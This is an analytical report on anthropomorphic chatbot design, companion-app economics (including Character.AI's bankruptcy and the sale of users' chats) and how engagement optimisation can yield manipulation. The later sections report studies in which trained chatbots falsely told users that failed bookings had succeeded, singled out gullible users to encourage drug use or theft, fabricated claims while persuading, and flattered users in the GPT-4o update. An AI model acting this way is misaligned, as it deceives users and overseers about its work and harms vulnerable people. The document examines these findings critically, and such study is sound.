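Warmth did the most to make the chatbot seem human, while competence did the most to make people trust it. Warmth also raised trust slightly, which it did not do in the six-country experiment. Each student compared nine versions, some deliberately cold, which probably exaggerated the differences. The students also only stated how much they trusted the chatbot, whereas participants in the six-country experiment risked points in a game. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so a company can get most of the effect with ordinary friendliness.

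A persona's wording has weaker effects on trust. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), eight chatbot personalities differed in how competent they seemed, but not significantly in how much people trusted them. The clearest difference was that people trusted pessimistic chatbots slightly less than optimistic ones.

### Pictures and confessions

Cues can also interfere with each other. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 Korean students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. Its picture was either a faceless robotic device or a photograph of a woman. In one version, Cure stated facts about problems such as academic stress. In another, it recounted a painful experience that someone else had told it about, which the researchers counted as light self-disclosure. In the third, it described the same experience as its own and said how it had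 felt. The students then rated how close they felt to Cure on a seven-point scale.

| Picture | No disclosure | Light | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Human photograph | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Cure's deep confessions worked best with a human face, and its robot version did better telling someone else's story. Jang and colleagues argue that people don't expect machines to feel, so a claim of deep feeling from something that looks like a machine puts them off. With the photograph, deep disclosure also raised trust in Cure's counselling skill from 3.2 to 4.3, so a social cue can raise trust, at least where the job seems to call for someone who understands pain. But the photograph achieved little by itself, and students who saw it rated Cure as less human-like overall and less authentic than students who saw the robot did.

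The robot's peak is the weakest part of the result because it falls in the one group from which the researchers removed 21 participants, after a burst of unusual responses. The students also chose prewritten lines by pressing buttons, so they never confided anything of their own.

A machine can get people to confide in it by first disclosing something about itself. In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), computers asked consumers personal questions. One version only asked the questions, while another displayed a fact about its hardware before each one. For example, before asking about the person's biggest disappointment in life, it displayed a message saying that it could run at 266 MHz but that few people needed such speed, so it "rarely gets used to its full potential". People revealed more to the version that disclosed facts about itself. The order of the questions also mattered. In a second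 experiment, an intimate exchange could affect how people behaved as consumers afterwards, so a company might gain more from such a machine than the information people disclose.

Moon's computer claimed no feelings, and its confession was a dry joke about processor speed. Some of the effect may not depend on the machine seeming like a person. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) reports online surveys, with no character, that asked 1,276 people 18 questions, some about drug use and sexual preferences. People disclosed more when the easy questions came first and when a statement explained why the survey wanted the information. An earlier study it describes found that people disclosed more after such an explanation than after an unrelated fact, so a good reason may matter more than an exchange of confidences. A face can even reduce disclosure. *From robots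 to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, reports a counselling study in which users disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, especially if its personality was introverted.

### Memory, voice and messages sent first

The evidence on memory comes mainly from interviews. Guo and colleagues spoke to eight people, most of them users of Chinese companion apps, about times when a chatbot remembered or forgot something. One said that when a character remembered on its own, "It feels like he is a real person". Another liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet, because the question continued a shared activity instead of drawing attention to the software's memory. But two days after a low mood, the same user was happily singing karaoke when the chatbot sent a worried "are you okay?", and the bad timing made it seem like a machine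 even though its memory was accurate.

The user who spoke of "a real person" had turned off the messages that the app sends unprompted. This is only one person's choice, but it shows that someone can enjoy a social cue during a conversation without wanting the app to start one. The interviews are not enough to estimate how much either cue changes how human the app seems, or how much people use it, across a larger group.

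The lack of evidence on voice is a bigger gap, because both of the largest experiments, by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, used only text. Schimmelpfennig's group thinks speech could produce stronger responses, which is plausible, but we can't estimate how much stronger from their results.

### The same cue in different countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries, who chatted with the same standard version of GPT-4o. On the five-point scale of human-likeness, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave it an average of 3.98. Those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. Ratings rose with age until roughly 50, then fell. They did not differ between men and women, or between heavy and light users of AI.

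In the later experiment, the most human-like chatbot clearly seemed more human to Brazilians, Germans and Americans, but not to Egyptians, Indians or Japanese. Brazilians also said they were more likely to use it again, trusted AI more and saw the chatbot more as a friend. Japanese participants whose chatbot had the human name, emojis and varied delays, but not the added warmth, said they were less likely to use it again, trusted AI less and saw the chatbot less as a friend. The researchers suggest that people who are used to human-like machines may notice flaws in the imitation more easily.

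These national results are tentative. Each version had about 100 participants per country, and the team compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. There is stronger evidence that responses to the same design vary by country than there is for any particular claim about Brazil or Japan.

How much a machine seems like a person also depends on the user's past experience. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people's view of their own AI companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. Someone with an AI companion may therefore respond socially to an assistant that others see as a tool.

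### Why some cues are useful

Many users want these features. In the ten-country survey, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. People may want things that turn out badly for them, and a four-minute chat about food is a poor basis for choosing a daily companion. Still, a company that adds warmth is often meeting a demand, and some users work hard to get more of it. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews to study people who have relationships with general assistants, mainly ChatGPT. These users write their own instructions to create a companion's character. When an update changes how it behaves, they use such instructions to restore the character or move it to another company's model.

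Some cues also make a product work better. A follow-up question can establish what the user meant. With memory, the user doesn't have to explain everything again. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed complained of having to supply the same instructions and materials twice for an image. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, people found the chatbot about half a point more useful on the seven-point scale when it was warm instead of cold, and nearly a full point more useful when it worked out what they were feeling. When it claimed to share the feeling, they found it more human but no more useful. So "That sounds stressful" may make a reply more useful, while "I get nervous at night too" mostly makes the chatbot seem more human.

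### How far developers can remove them

Developers can remove many of the cues that make a machine seem human. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collected methods from earlier research and from 350 people asked to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. A developer can replace "I" with "this system", cut apologies and expressions of emotion, avoid verbs such as "think", or add a reminder that the text comes from an AI. Of the 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

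The edits are fiddly because one phrase can contain several cues. "I'm sorry" implies an emotion, sympathy for the user and a self that feels both. The standard disclaimer, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", still refers to the AI as "I". Participants also saw human qualities in details that developers would probably overlook. Some thought that a long answer showed consideration, or that the line "Confidence: 100%" suggested an ability to reflect. Two people judged each of the 700 replies, and for about 80% of them, at least one of the two found something human-like. The replies were chosen to cover a wide range of human-like behaviour, so the share in everyday use may be lower.

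The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a machine can still seem somewhat human without most of the 14 behaviours. When a prompt removed most of them from Gemini, people still rated it 3.25 out of 5, slightly to the human side of the midpoint.

The remaining cues come mostly from the conversation itself. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people in ten countries what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 22% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 1 in 200 brought up consciousness, although 75% had called the chatbot at least somewhat conscious when asked about it. A developer can delete "I'll be thinking of you tomorrow" from a chatbot's replies without making its advice about sleep any worse, but a chatbot that seemed less human because it followed the conversation less well would also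 be worse at its job.

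## How does a social response become revenue?

When a chatbot writes "I'll be thinking of you tomorrow", the company earns money only if the user then pays, keeps paying, looks at advertisements or supplies information that somebody else will pay for. The argument's second premise, that companies can turn social responses into money, depends on whether enough users do one of these things to cover the cost of serving all of them. The fullest evidence comes from Character.AI, which had millions of users and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

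### Ways to charge for a conversation

Character.AI lets people chat for free and sells a $9.99 monthly subscription that includes faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with characters, according to Sacra's *character ai*, a profile by an investment-research firm. An app can also sell extras as in-app purchases or charge for time. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by a consumer-advocacy group, mentions a virtual girlfriend that cost $1 a minute.

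Other money comes from people who never talk to the chatbot. Advertisers pay to reach its users, and what users disclose can help target the ads more precisely. Public Citizen notes that soon after Snapchat made its My AI chatbot free, the company said it would use the billions of messages people had sent to refine its advertising. Investors and buyers pay for the company itself, sometimes long before it has any income. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI that valued it at $1 billion, although it reported no revenue.

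Public Citizen argues that these sources of income give companies a reason to make chatbots seem human. It cites market research in which human-like design made people more likely to start using a product, to keep using it and to say they would buy something. It also cites Microsoft, which expected that more human-like replies from its Bing chatbot would attract people to its search engine. Each extra percentage point of the search market would bring in an estimated $2 billion.

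Most of this research predates language models, and people who intend to buy something may not do so. In their six-country experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found no gain in trust from human-like design, though Public Citizen had expected one. A company can still profit without that gain if people keep coming back. Public Citizen objects only to human-like features that are of little use but suggest feelings or understanding the product lacks, not to a navigation device that reads directions aloud.

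### What a delayed cancellation is worth

Retention is the share of users who stay over a period, and churn is the share who leave. A toy example, with invented numbers, shows why companies care so much about churn. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and costs $4 a month to serve, mostly in computing, so the company keeps $6. If 20% of subscribers leave each month, everyone pays for the first month, 80% pay for the second, 64% for the third, and so on. These shares add up to 1 ÷ 0.20, or five months for the average subscriber. More generally:

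value of a subscriber = (monthly price − monthly cost) ÷ monthly churn

| Monthly churn | Average stay | Monthly cost to serve | Value of a subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | $4.00 | $30 |
| 15% | 6.7 months | $4.00 | $40 |
| 15% | 6.7 months | $5.50 | $30 |

If attachment to a character lowers churn from 20% to 15%, each subscriber is worth $10 more. The company gets the same $10 whether people stay because the product comforts them or because leaving makes them feel guilty. But a plea to stay can raise churn because some users resent it.

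In the last row, the attached subscriber also chats more, which raises the cost of serving her to $5.50 and cancels the entire gain. Under a flat subscription, the most profitable customer is fond enough of the chatbot to keep paying but doesn't talk to it much, like a gym member who rarely visits.

### What each kind of income encourages

The effect of an extra hour of conversation depends on how the company charges.

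| Source of income | Effect of an extra hour of chat | When the company earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Adds cost | Users put off cancelling |
| Charge per minute | Adds income | Conversations run long |
| In-app purchases | Adds cost, unless the user buys something | Users want something the free version lacks |
| Advertising | Adds income if the advertisements earn more than the computing costs | Users chat for longer or return more often |
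| Data | Adds information | Users reveal more about themselves |
| Investment or sale | Adds cost now but may raise the price later | Growth and heavy use impress a buyer |

When a chatbot ends every reply with a question, a company funded by advertising can show another ad each time the user answers. A company funded by subscriptions pays to generate each reply and gains only if the habit of answering makes users less likely to cancel. It therefore has more reason to make cancelling feel like ending a relationship than to prolong any one conversation.

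Switching from advertising to subscriptions therefore would not remove the incentive to exploit attachment, though it would change where a company applies the pressure. Many companies combine the two, showing advertisements to free users and charging subscribers a flat fee, so a long conversation can earn the company money with a free user but cost it money with a subscriber.

### Character.AI's accounts

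Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The next day, chief executive Colin Adams gave the court a sworn account of how Character Technologies had made and lost money. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports the income, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports the costs, citing the news site 404 Media.

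Adams also works for the firm that the company proposed as its financial adviser in the bankruptcy. He had some reason to present a sale as the only option, but he gave the figures under oath.

| Amount per month | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $13.8 million (2024) | $7.0 million (average, January to August) |
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August) |
| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August) |

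Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025. At the 2024 rate, the $150 million investors put in during 2023 would have paid for about 11 months of computing. The company then cut the cost by moving to cheaper chips and adapting models that other developers had released instead of building its own. It launched advertising in mid-2025, introduced in-app purchases in early 2026, and agreed new incentive terms with a large advertising provider in March 2026. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of that in August 2026, so in-app purchases either brought in very little or were counted under one of those headings.

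The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits added to its costs and, as Rijo reports, scared away investors who might have covered the losses. But the company would have lost money even without the lawsuits, because its peak revenue was about a quarter less than its average computing bill, and it also had to pay staff. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court much the same.

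Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026) reports that the company still had about $59.4 million in the bank at the time of the filing, enough to cover roughly seven months of such losses.

### Did attachment pay?

Adams told the court that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it, or roughly 730 million hours a month in total. Dividing the company's computing costs and revenue by those hours suggests that an hour of chat cost about one cent in computing and brought in about 0.7 cents, including a third of a cent from advertising. If some monthly users don't chat every day, the true number of hours is lower and all three amounts rise proportionally, but computing still costs more than the company earns.

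The company made money on subscribers and lost it on free users. At $9.99 each, $2.8 million a month in subscriptions corresponds to around 280,000 subscribers, or about 2% of monthly users. The average user cost 58 cents a month in computing, and a subscriber who cost five times as much would still have been very profitable. The other 98% of users brought in about 21 cents each from advertising, so the company lost some 37 cents a month on each of them, or more than $4 million in all.

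Even two hours of use a day, which is a lot of attention, did not bring in enough revenue to cover its cost. Each additional hour from a free user increased the losses unless it eventually led that user to subscribe. On these figures, a company that cared only about profit would have wanted most of its users to talk less. If other companion apps have similar costs, critics are wrong to assume that more engagement always means more money in the present business.

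The critical reading starts from the company's response to its losses. It increased revenue mainly by making more money from about the same amount of use. Sacra reports 20 million monthly users in early 2024, at 75 minutes a day, or about 25 million hours in total. The later figures Adams gave the court were 12 million users at 120 minutes, or 24 million hours. Over roughly the same period, subscription revenue more than quadrupled, and advertising grew from nothing to almost half of income. The comparison is rough because the two usage figures come from different sources. Rijo also points out that the two-hour average may date from before the company stopped minors from having open-ended chats, a change it began in October 2025.

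The sceptical reading describes August 2026 well, but costs and advertising were changing fast. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that a single technical improvement in January 2026 halved the cost of producing each piece of text. If computing costs per hour halved again and advertising income per hour doubled, an extra hour from a free user would earn the company money instead of losing it, and the company would profit from every feature that kept people talking. Costs seem likely to keep falling. Advertising growth is less certain, because a fivefold rise in a new business's first 13 months doesn't reliably predict the next 13.

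Other companies may already have reached that point. Mobile revenue from companion apps grew more than twelvefold in three years and reached $150 million for January to March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Sacra estimates that Chai, a rival character app, reached about $40 million in annual revenue with over 10 million users. That is less than $4 per user, compared with $5.30 at Character.AI's August 2026 rate, so any advantage Chai has must come from lower costs. Chai uses its own smaller models, and according to Sacra's *CHAI's Inference Infrastructure Advantage* it has gone from renting chips to running thousands of them. Replika has far fewer users than Character.AI but earns more from each because it relies more on subscriptions.

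These estimates cover revenue, not profit, so they can't show that attachment is profitable at any of these firms. They do suggest that a firm could make it profitable by persuading more users to pay or by making each conversation very cheap to provide. To cover its whole loss through subscriptions, Character.AI would have needed about 9% of its monthly users to pay instead of 2%, even before the app stores' commissions.

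### The sale of the chats

The bankruptcy also put the relationships themselves up for sale. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, and 66 of the 86 employees accepted jobs there. Disney did not want the app, which the company offered separately along with its users' accounts and conversations.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on November 13, 2026. The next day, Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to open the auction. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure before approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

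In October, 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, asked the court to protect users' data in any sale. The draft contract contained none of their nine conditions, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 went further by requiring a court order that allowed the chats to be transferred without users' further consent, and the privacy promises ended once the sale closed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

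On November 24, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. They said it covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they said the data included chat histories linked to user profiles, internet addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Some people had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general also quoted the line "we do not sell personal information" from the company's privacy policy.

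Character.ai held the auction on December 1 and announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Under the announced terms, the buyer would receive no accounts or data of users under 18, which would still leave roughly 19 million American accounts. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both deals still needed court approval on December 6, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8. If the judge approves them, the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

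Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the app, and that the data is moving so people can keep their characters and chat histories. This is plausible, since a data broker would have little use for an app that loses millions of dollars a month. But the histories are still valuable to the buyer, because many users would have less reason to return to a character that forgot every earlier conversation.

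The winning bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate, or $2.70 per monthly user. The bid also pays for the brand, the software and the models, so the relationships alone are worth less than that. Even so, a company that failed to earn enough from its users' attachment could still sell what a buyer would need to keep that attachment going. Users had confided in a company that told them it did not sell personal information, and they had no say in who would own their conversations next.

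### The surveillance-capitalism argument

Some critics think subscriptions and advertisements are only the visible part of the business. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that large internet companies collect data about what people do online, use it to predict their behaviour and sell those predictions to advertisers. Better predictions sell for more, so the companies always want more data. Because they also control what people see, they can steer people towards a click or a purchase as well as predict it.

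Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, apply this to chatbots. They give four reasons why human-like design suits such a business:

- People who see a chatbot as a friend tell it more intimate things, which makes the data better.
- People who depend on it for company, advice and work use it more often, which produces more data.
- A friendly character hides the company behind it, so users do not notice who is collecting the information.
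- Users who feel attached to a chatbot will resist rules that would change it.

This argument doesn't rest on measurements, and Character.AI's financial accounts offer little support for its first two points. Users spent two hours a day writing to chatbots that played therapists and lovers, yet advertising earned the company 21 cents per user per month. If intimate data were as valuable as the theory suggests, one might expect more. But this is a weak test, because it isn't clear whether advertisers could target ads based on what users had written, and the company had been selling ads for little more than a year.

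The third point is stronger. A teenager who typed a secret to a "therapist" character had in practice given it to a company, which later tried to transfer it to a buyer it would not at first name. Nothing in the chat window indicated that this could happen. People also confide secrets through email and search engines, but companies do not present those services as someone who cares.

For the fourth point, Olof-Ors and Smit rely on users' reaction when Replika removed its erotic features in 2023. Some users compared the change to a lobotomy. The episode shows that users can experience a software change as an injury to someone they love. But they were reacting to a company's decision, so their anger doesn't show whether they would have opposed a law. They might even have welcomed a law that stopped companies from suddenly altering a companion.

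### Competition

Competition can push a company towards social design even if its managers would rather avoid it. In the toy example, a company with 15% churn can spend up to $40 to win a subscriber without losing money, while a plainer rival with 20% churn can spend up to $30. If advertising costs $35 per subscriber, only the company with the more attached users can afford to grow. The rival can lose even if its product is just as good at conversation, because it lets people leave more easily.

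Free products from large companies add to the pressure on start-ups. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* points out that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer character chat at a loss because it keeps people inside their larger products. A start-up has to pay its computing bill from what its chats earn. It can't easily raise its price when a similar product is free, so it has to look for other income, such as advertising and in-app purchases.

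Some makers of general assistants have moved in the same direction. ChatGPT began to carry advertising in 2026, and xAI has offered animated companions inside its assistant, Grok, since 2025. Advertising can turn long personal conversations, which used to be only a cost, into a source of income. A companion feature gives an assistant's maker a reason to care whether users feel attached to a particular character. Neither step proves that a company has tuned its assistant to hold people's attention.

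Competition can also protect users, because a person who feels manipulated can switch to another product. This works best when switching is easy, and a shared history makes it harder, because a new chatbot has no record of the user's driving test or difficult mother. Some of the people Lee, Bo and colleagues studied rebuild their companion on another company's model, but that takes skill and patience. A company therefore gains from making its chatbot's memory good and hard to export.

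### What holds companies back

Reputation matters most to companies that need investors or well-known partners. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors even though teenagers were a large part of its audience. It did so only after families had sued and the damage to its reputation was deterring the investors it needed. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company describing the steps as "more conservative than our peers". So a company will sometimes give up engagement when the legal and reputational harm is great enough.

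A company that earns most of its money from businesses has good reason to keep its general assistant brief and predictable, because employers are paying for finished work. An assistant that kept an accountant chatting about her weekend would waste her employer's money. But the same model can run under different instructions, so the company can sell a plain version to businesses and a warm one to consumers.

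App stores and payment firms could be a stronger check. Character.AI's court papers show that its income passed through only a few companies. Stripe processed web subscriptions, Apple and Google passed on in-app purchases, and advertising partners paid by bank transfer. Any of them could have cut off a large share of the revenue. Apple and Google can remove apps that break their rules, but a rule against sexual content or missing age checks is much easier to write and enforce than one against a character that seems hurt when the user leaves. They also take a commission on many purchases, so they earn money from the attachment they would have to police.

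All these restraints work better on large, visible companies than on small ones. A start-up that rents its model and has no business customers can launch an "AI girlfriend" under one name and start again under another if the first becomes notorious.

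## Can a product learn to manipulate without anyone intending it?

A start-up can end up with a character that seems hurt when the user leaves even if nobody at the company thought of the idea. Software can find it by trial and error, provided the company records what users do and favours the replies that keep them talking. The method has four steps:

1. The company logs each reply and what the user did next, such as writing back, asking for a different reply, pressing thumbs-up or closing the app.
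2. Software labels each reply a success or a failure, for example by whether the user wrote back.
3. The company trains a reward model on these labels. This is a second model that reads a conversation and a possible reply, then predicts the chance of success. The prediction serves as the reply's score.
4. The company uses the scores. The cheap way is to have the chatbot draft several replies to each message and send only the one with the highest score. The more thorough way is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

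The new conversations go into the log, and the cycle starts again.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a user types "I should go to bed", and the chatbot drafts two replies. The reward model has learned from the logs how often people wrote back after similar replies.

| Draft reply | Users who left after similar replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Good night! Sleep well." | 90% | 0.10 |
| "Already? I was just about to tell you something." | 60% | 0.40 |

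The selector sends the second reply because fewer users leave after it. Some of the extra 30% stayed out of curiosity, some out of guilt, and some because they were glad of an excuse, but the log doesn't record these reasons or how tired the users were the next day. The engineer who built the selector may never have read either reply.

Suppose the chatbot writes a reply of the second kind one time in ten. If it drafts four replies and the selector always picks that kind when it can, users will get one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). With sixteen drafts, they will get one 81% of the time. These increases require no change to the chatbot. Reinforcement learning would also make the chatbot write such replies more often than one time in ten.

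A company can select in the same way without training anything. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, compares the groups on a measure such as time spent, and keeps the version that does better. The versions may differ by only one line in the system prompt. If users stay longer with a character that sulks when they say goodbye, the company keeps that version, and the next test starts from it. A/B testing is slower than using a reward model because each test compares two whole versions, which somebody has to write.

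The person who sets a model's goal doesn't have to think of the manipulative tactic. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns of conversation, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra goals, such as keeping the dialogue going or making the user more dependent. The model's mix of tactics changed substantially and tended towards emotional control. Asking for more dependence is hardly innocent, but a product manager might write "keep the conversation going" without considering that it could lead to manipulation.

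### The Chai experiment

The company behind the character app Chai published an early version of the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a small open language model on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained reward models on logged conversations from the app. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

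In A/B tests, the best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer. Each tenfold increase in the number of logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, so an app with more users can build a better reward model. The team also followed new users for thirty days, in groups of at least 10,000, to see how many were still using the app. The table compares the chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

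| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label for whether people write back lengthened conversations the most but helped retention the least, so a company that charges a flat subscription would be working against its own income if it trained only on that label.

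Much of the gain in retention may also have a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the model wrote fewer bad replies. People ask for a different reply when the first one is bad, and small models in 2023 wrote many bad ones. The star ratings that some users gave support this explanation. A reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to seek out four-star replies had no clear effect.

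Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, none of which can distinguish a better reply from a clingier one. The paper is also rough, with some results still given as "X%". It did establish that a small company could raise retention by nearly a third with data its users produced for free.

### Meta's characters

Meta has since used a more elaborate version of the method in much larger products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, split into breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them when they did). In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions that followed the July 2024 public launch did better than the model they replaced. The largest gains were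 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict real users' behavior, including whether they would write back within ten minutes or press thumbs-up. The team concluded that it should not use these predictions directly in reinforcement learning. People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanks them and wishes them good night, so the thumbs-up predictor gave high scores to flattery. A label based on writing back has the opposite bias, because it counts every good night as a failure. Meta now uses the two predictions only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, which is still a form of selection, though a weaker one.

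The developer optimized version 12 too hard for reward. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but depth fell by 2.9% and the characters' messages filled up with emojis. The team now tries to keep the share of comparisons a new version wins below 65%.

This safeguard protects engagement, so it protects users only from tactics that drive them away. A tactic that made people feel guilty and kept them chatting would count as a success. Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, preachiness, emojis, message length and positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60% of replies. Their list of main measures doesn't include guilt or dependence. Meta did screen for unsafe replies, using rules from its general-purpose Llama models.

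### Singling out the gullible

The clearest demonstration uses simulated users, because no company would knowingly train a chatbot on its customers to see how harmful it could become. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had language models play the users of a small Llama model with ordinary safety training. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then collected new ratings and repeated the process.

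Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage people who said they wanted to take drugs or steal.

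It isn't realistic for every therapy user to reward such encouragement, so the researchers divided the users into a gullible group that rewarded it and a group that wanted sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. Treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one group or the other, but the conversations contained clues about who was gullible, so training could find a policy that pleased both. These clues didn't have to be blatant, since the targeting persisted when the researchers stopped telling the model that these users were gullible.

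They tried two remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to three-quarters of the data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked better than it was.
- **Filtering.** Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

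Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

The researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful replies would be rewarded. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic because the user's risky choice always turned out well. They trained over only one or two turns at a time, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the 2% result shows that a harmful tactic can spread even if most users would reject it, contrary to a common reassurance.

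Later work rewarded persuasion instead of approval and got a similar result. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes two small Qwen3 models rewarded only for how far they changed another party's belief. Misaligned strategies, a category that includes coercion, became more than 25% more common, and the models made things up more than four times as often per game, although the researchers had not rewarded lying itself. A company that trained a sales agent by rewarding only completed sales would create much the same conditions.

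### The flattering update

The best-documented case in a deployed product involved ChatGPT, a general assistant that had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

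OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and described no test of the ratings signal on its own, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

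The A/B test also failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks. It decided to trust the users and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

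OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, yet it released a sycophantic update after user ratings had influenced both the training and the decision to launch. To its credit, the company withdrew the update within days, although the sycophancy was so obvious that users noticed it almost at once. A smaller shift in the same direction could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

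### Why flattery wins the test

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, help explain why an A/B test would favour such a model. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Their test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

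The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. The endorsing version agreed with people about as often as commercial models do. The table shows how its users' average ratings differed from those of people who talked to the critical version.

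| What participants rated | Difference with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
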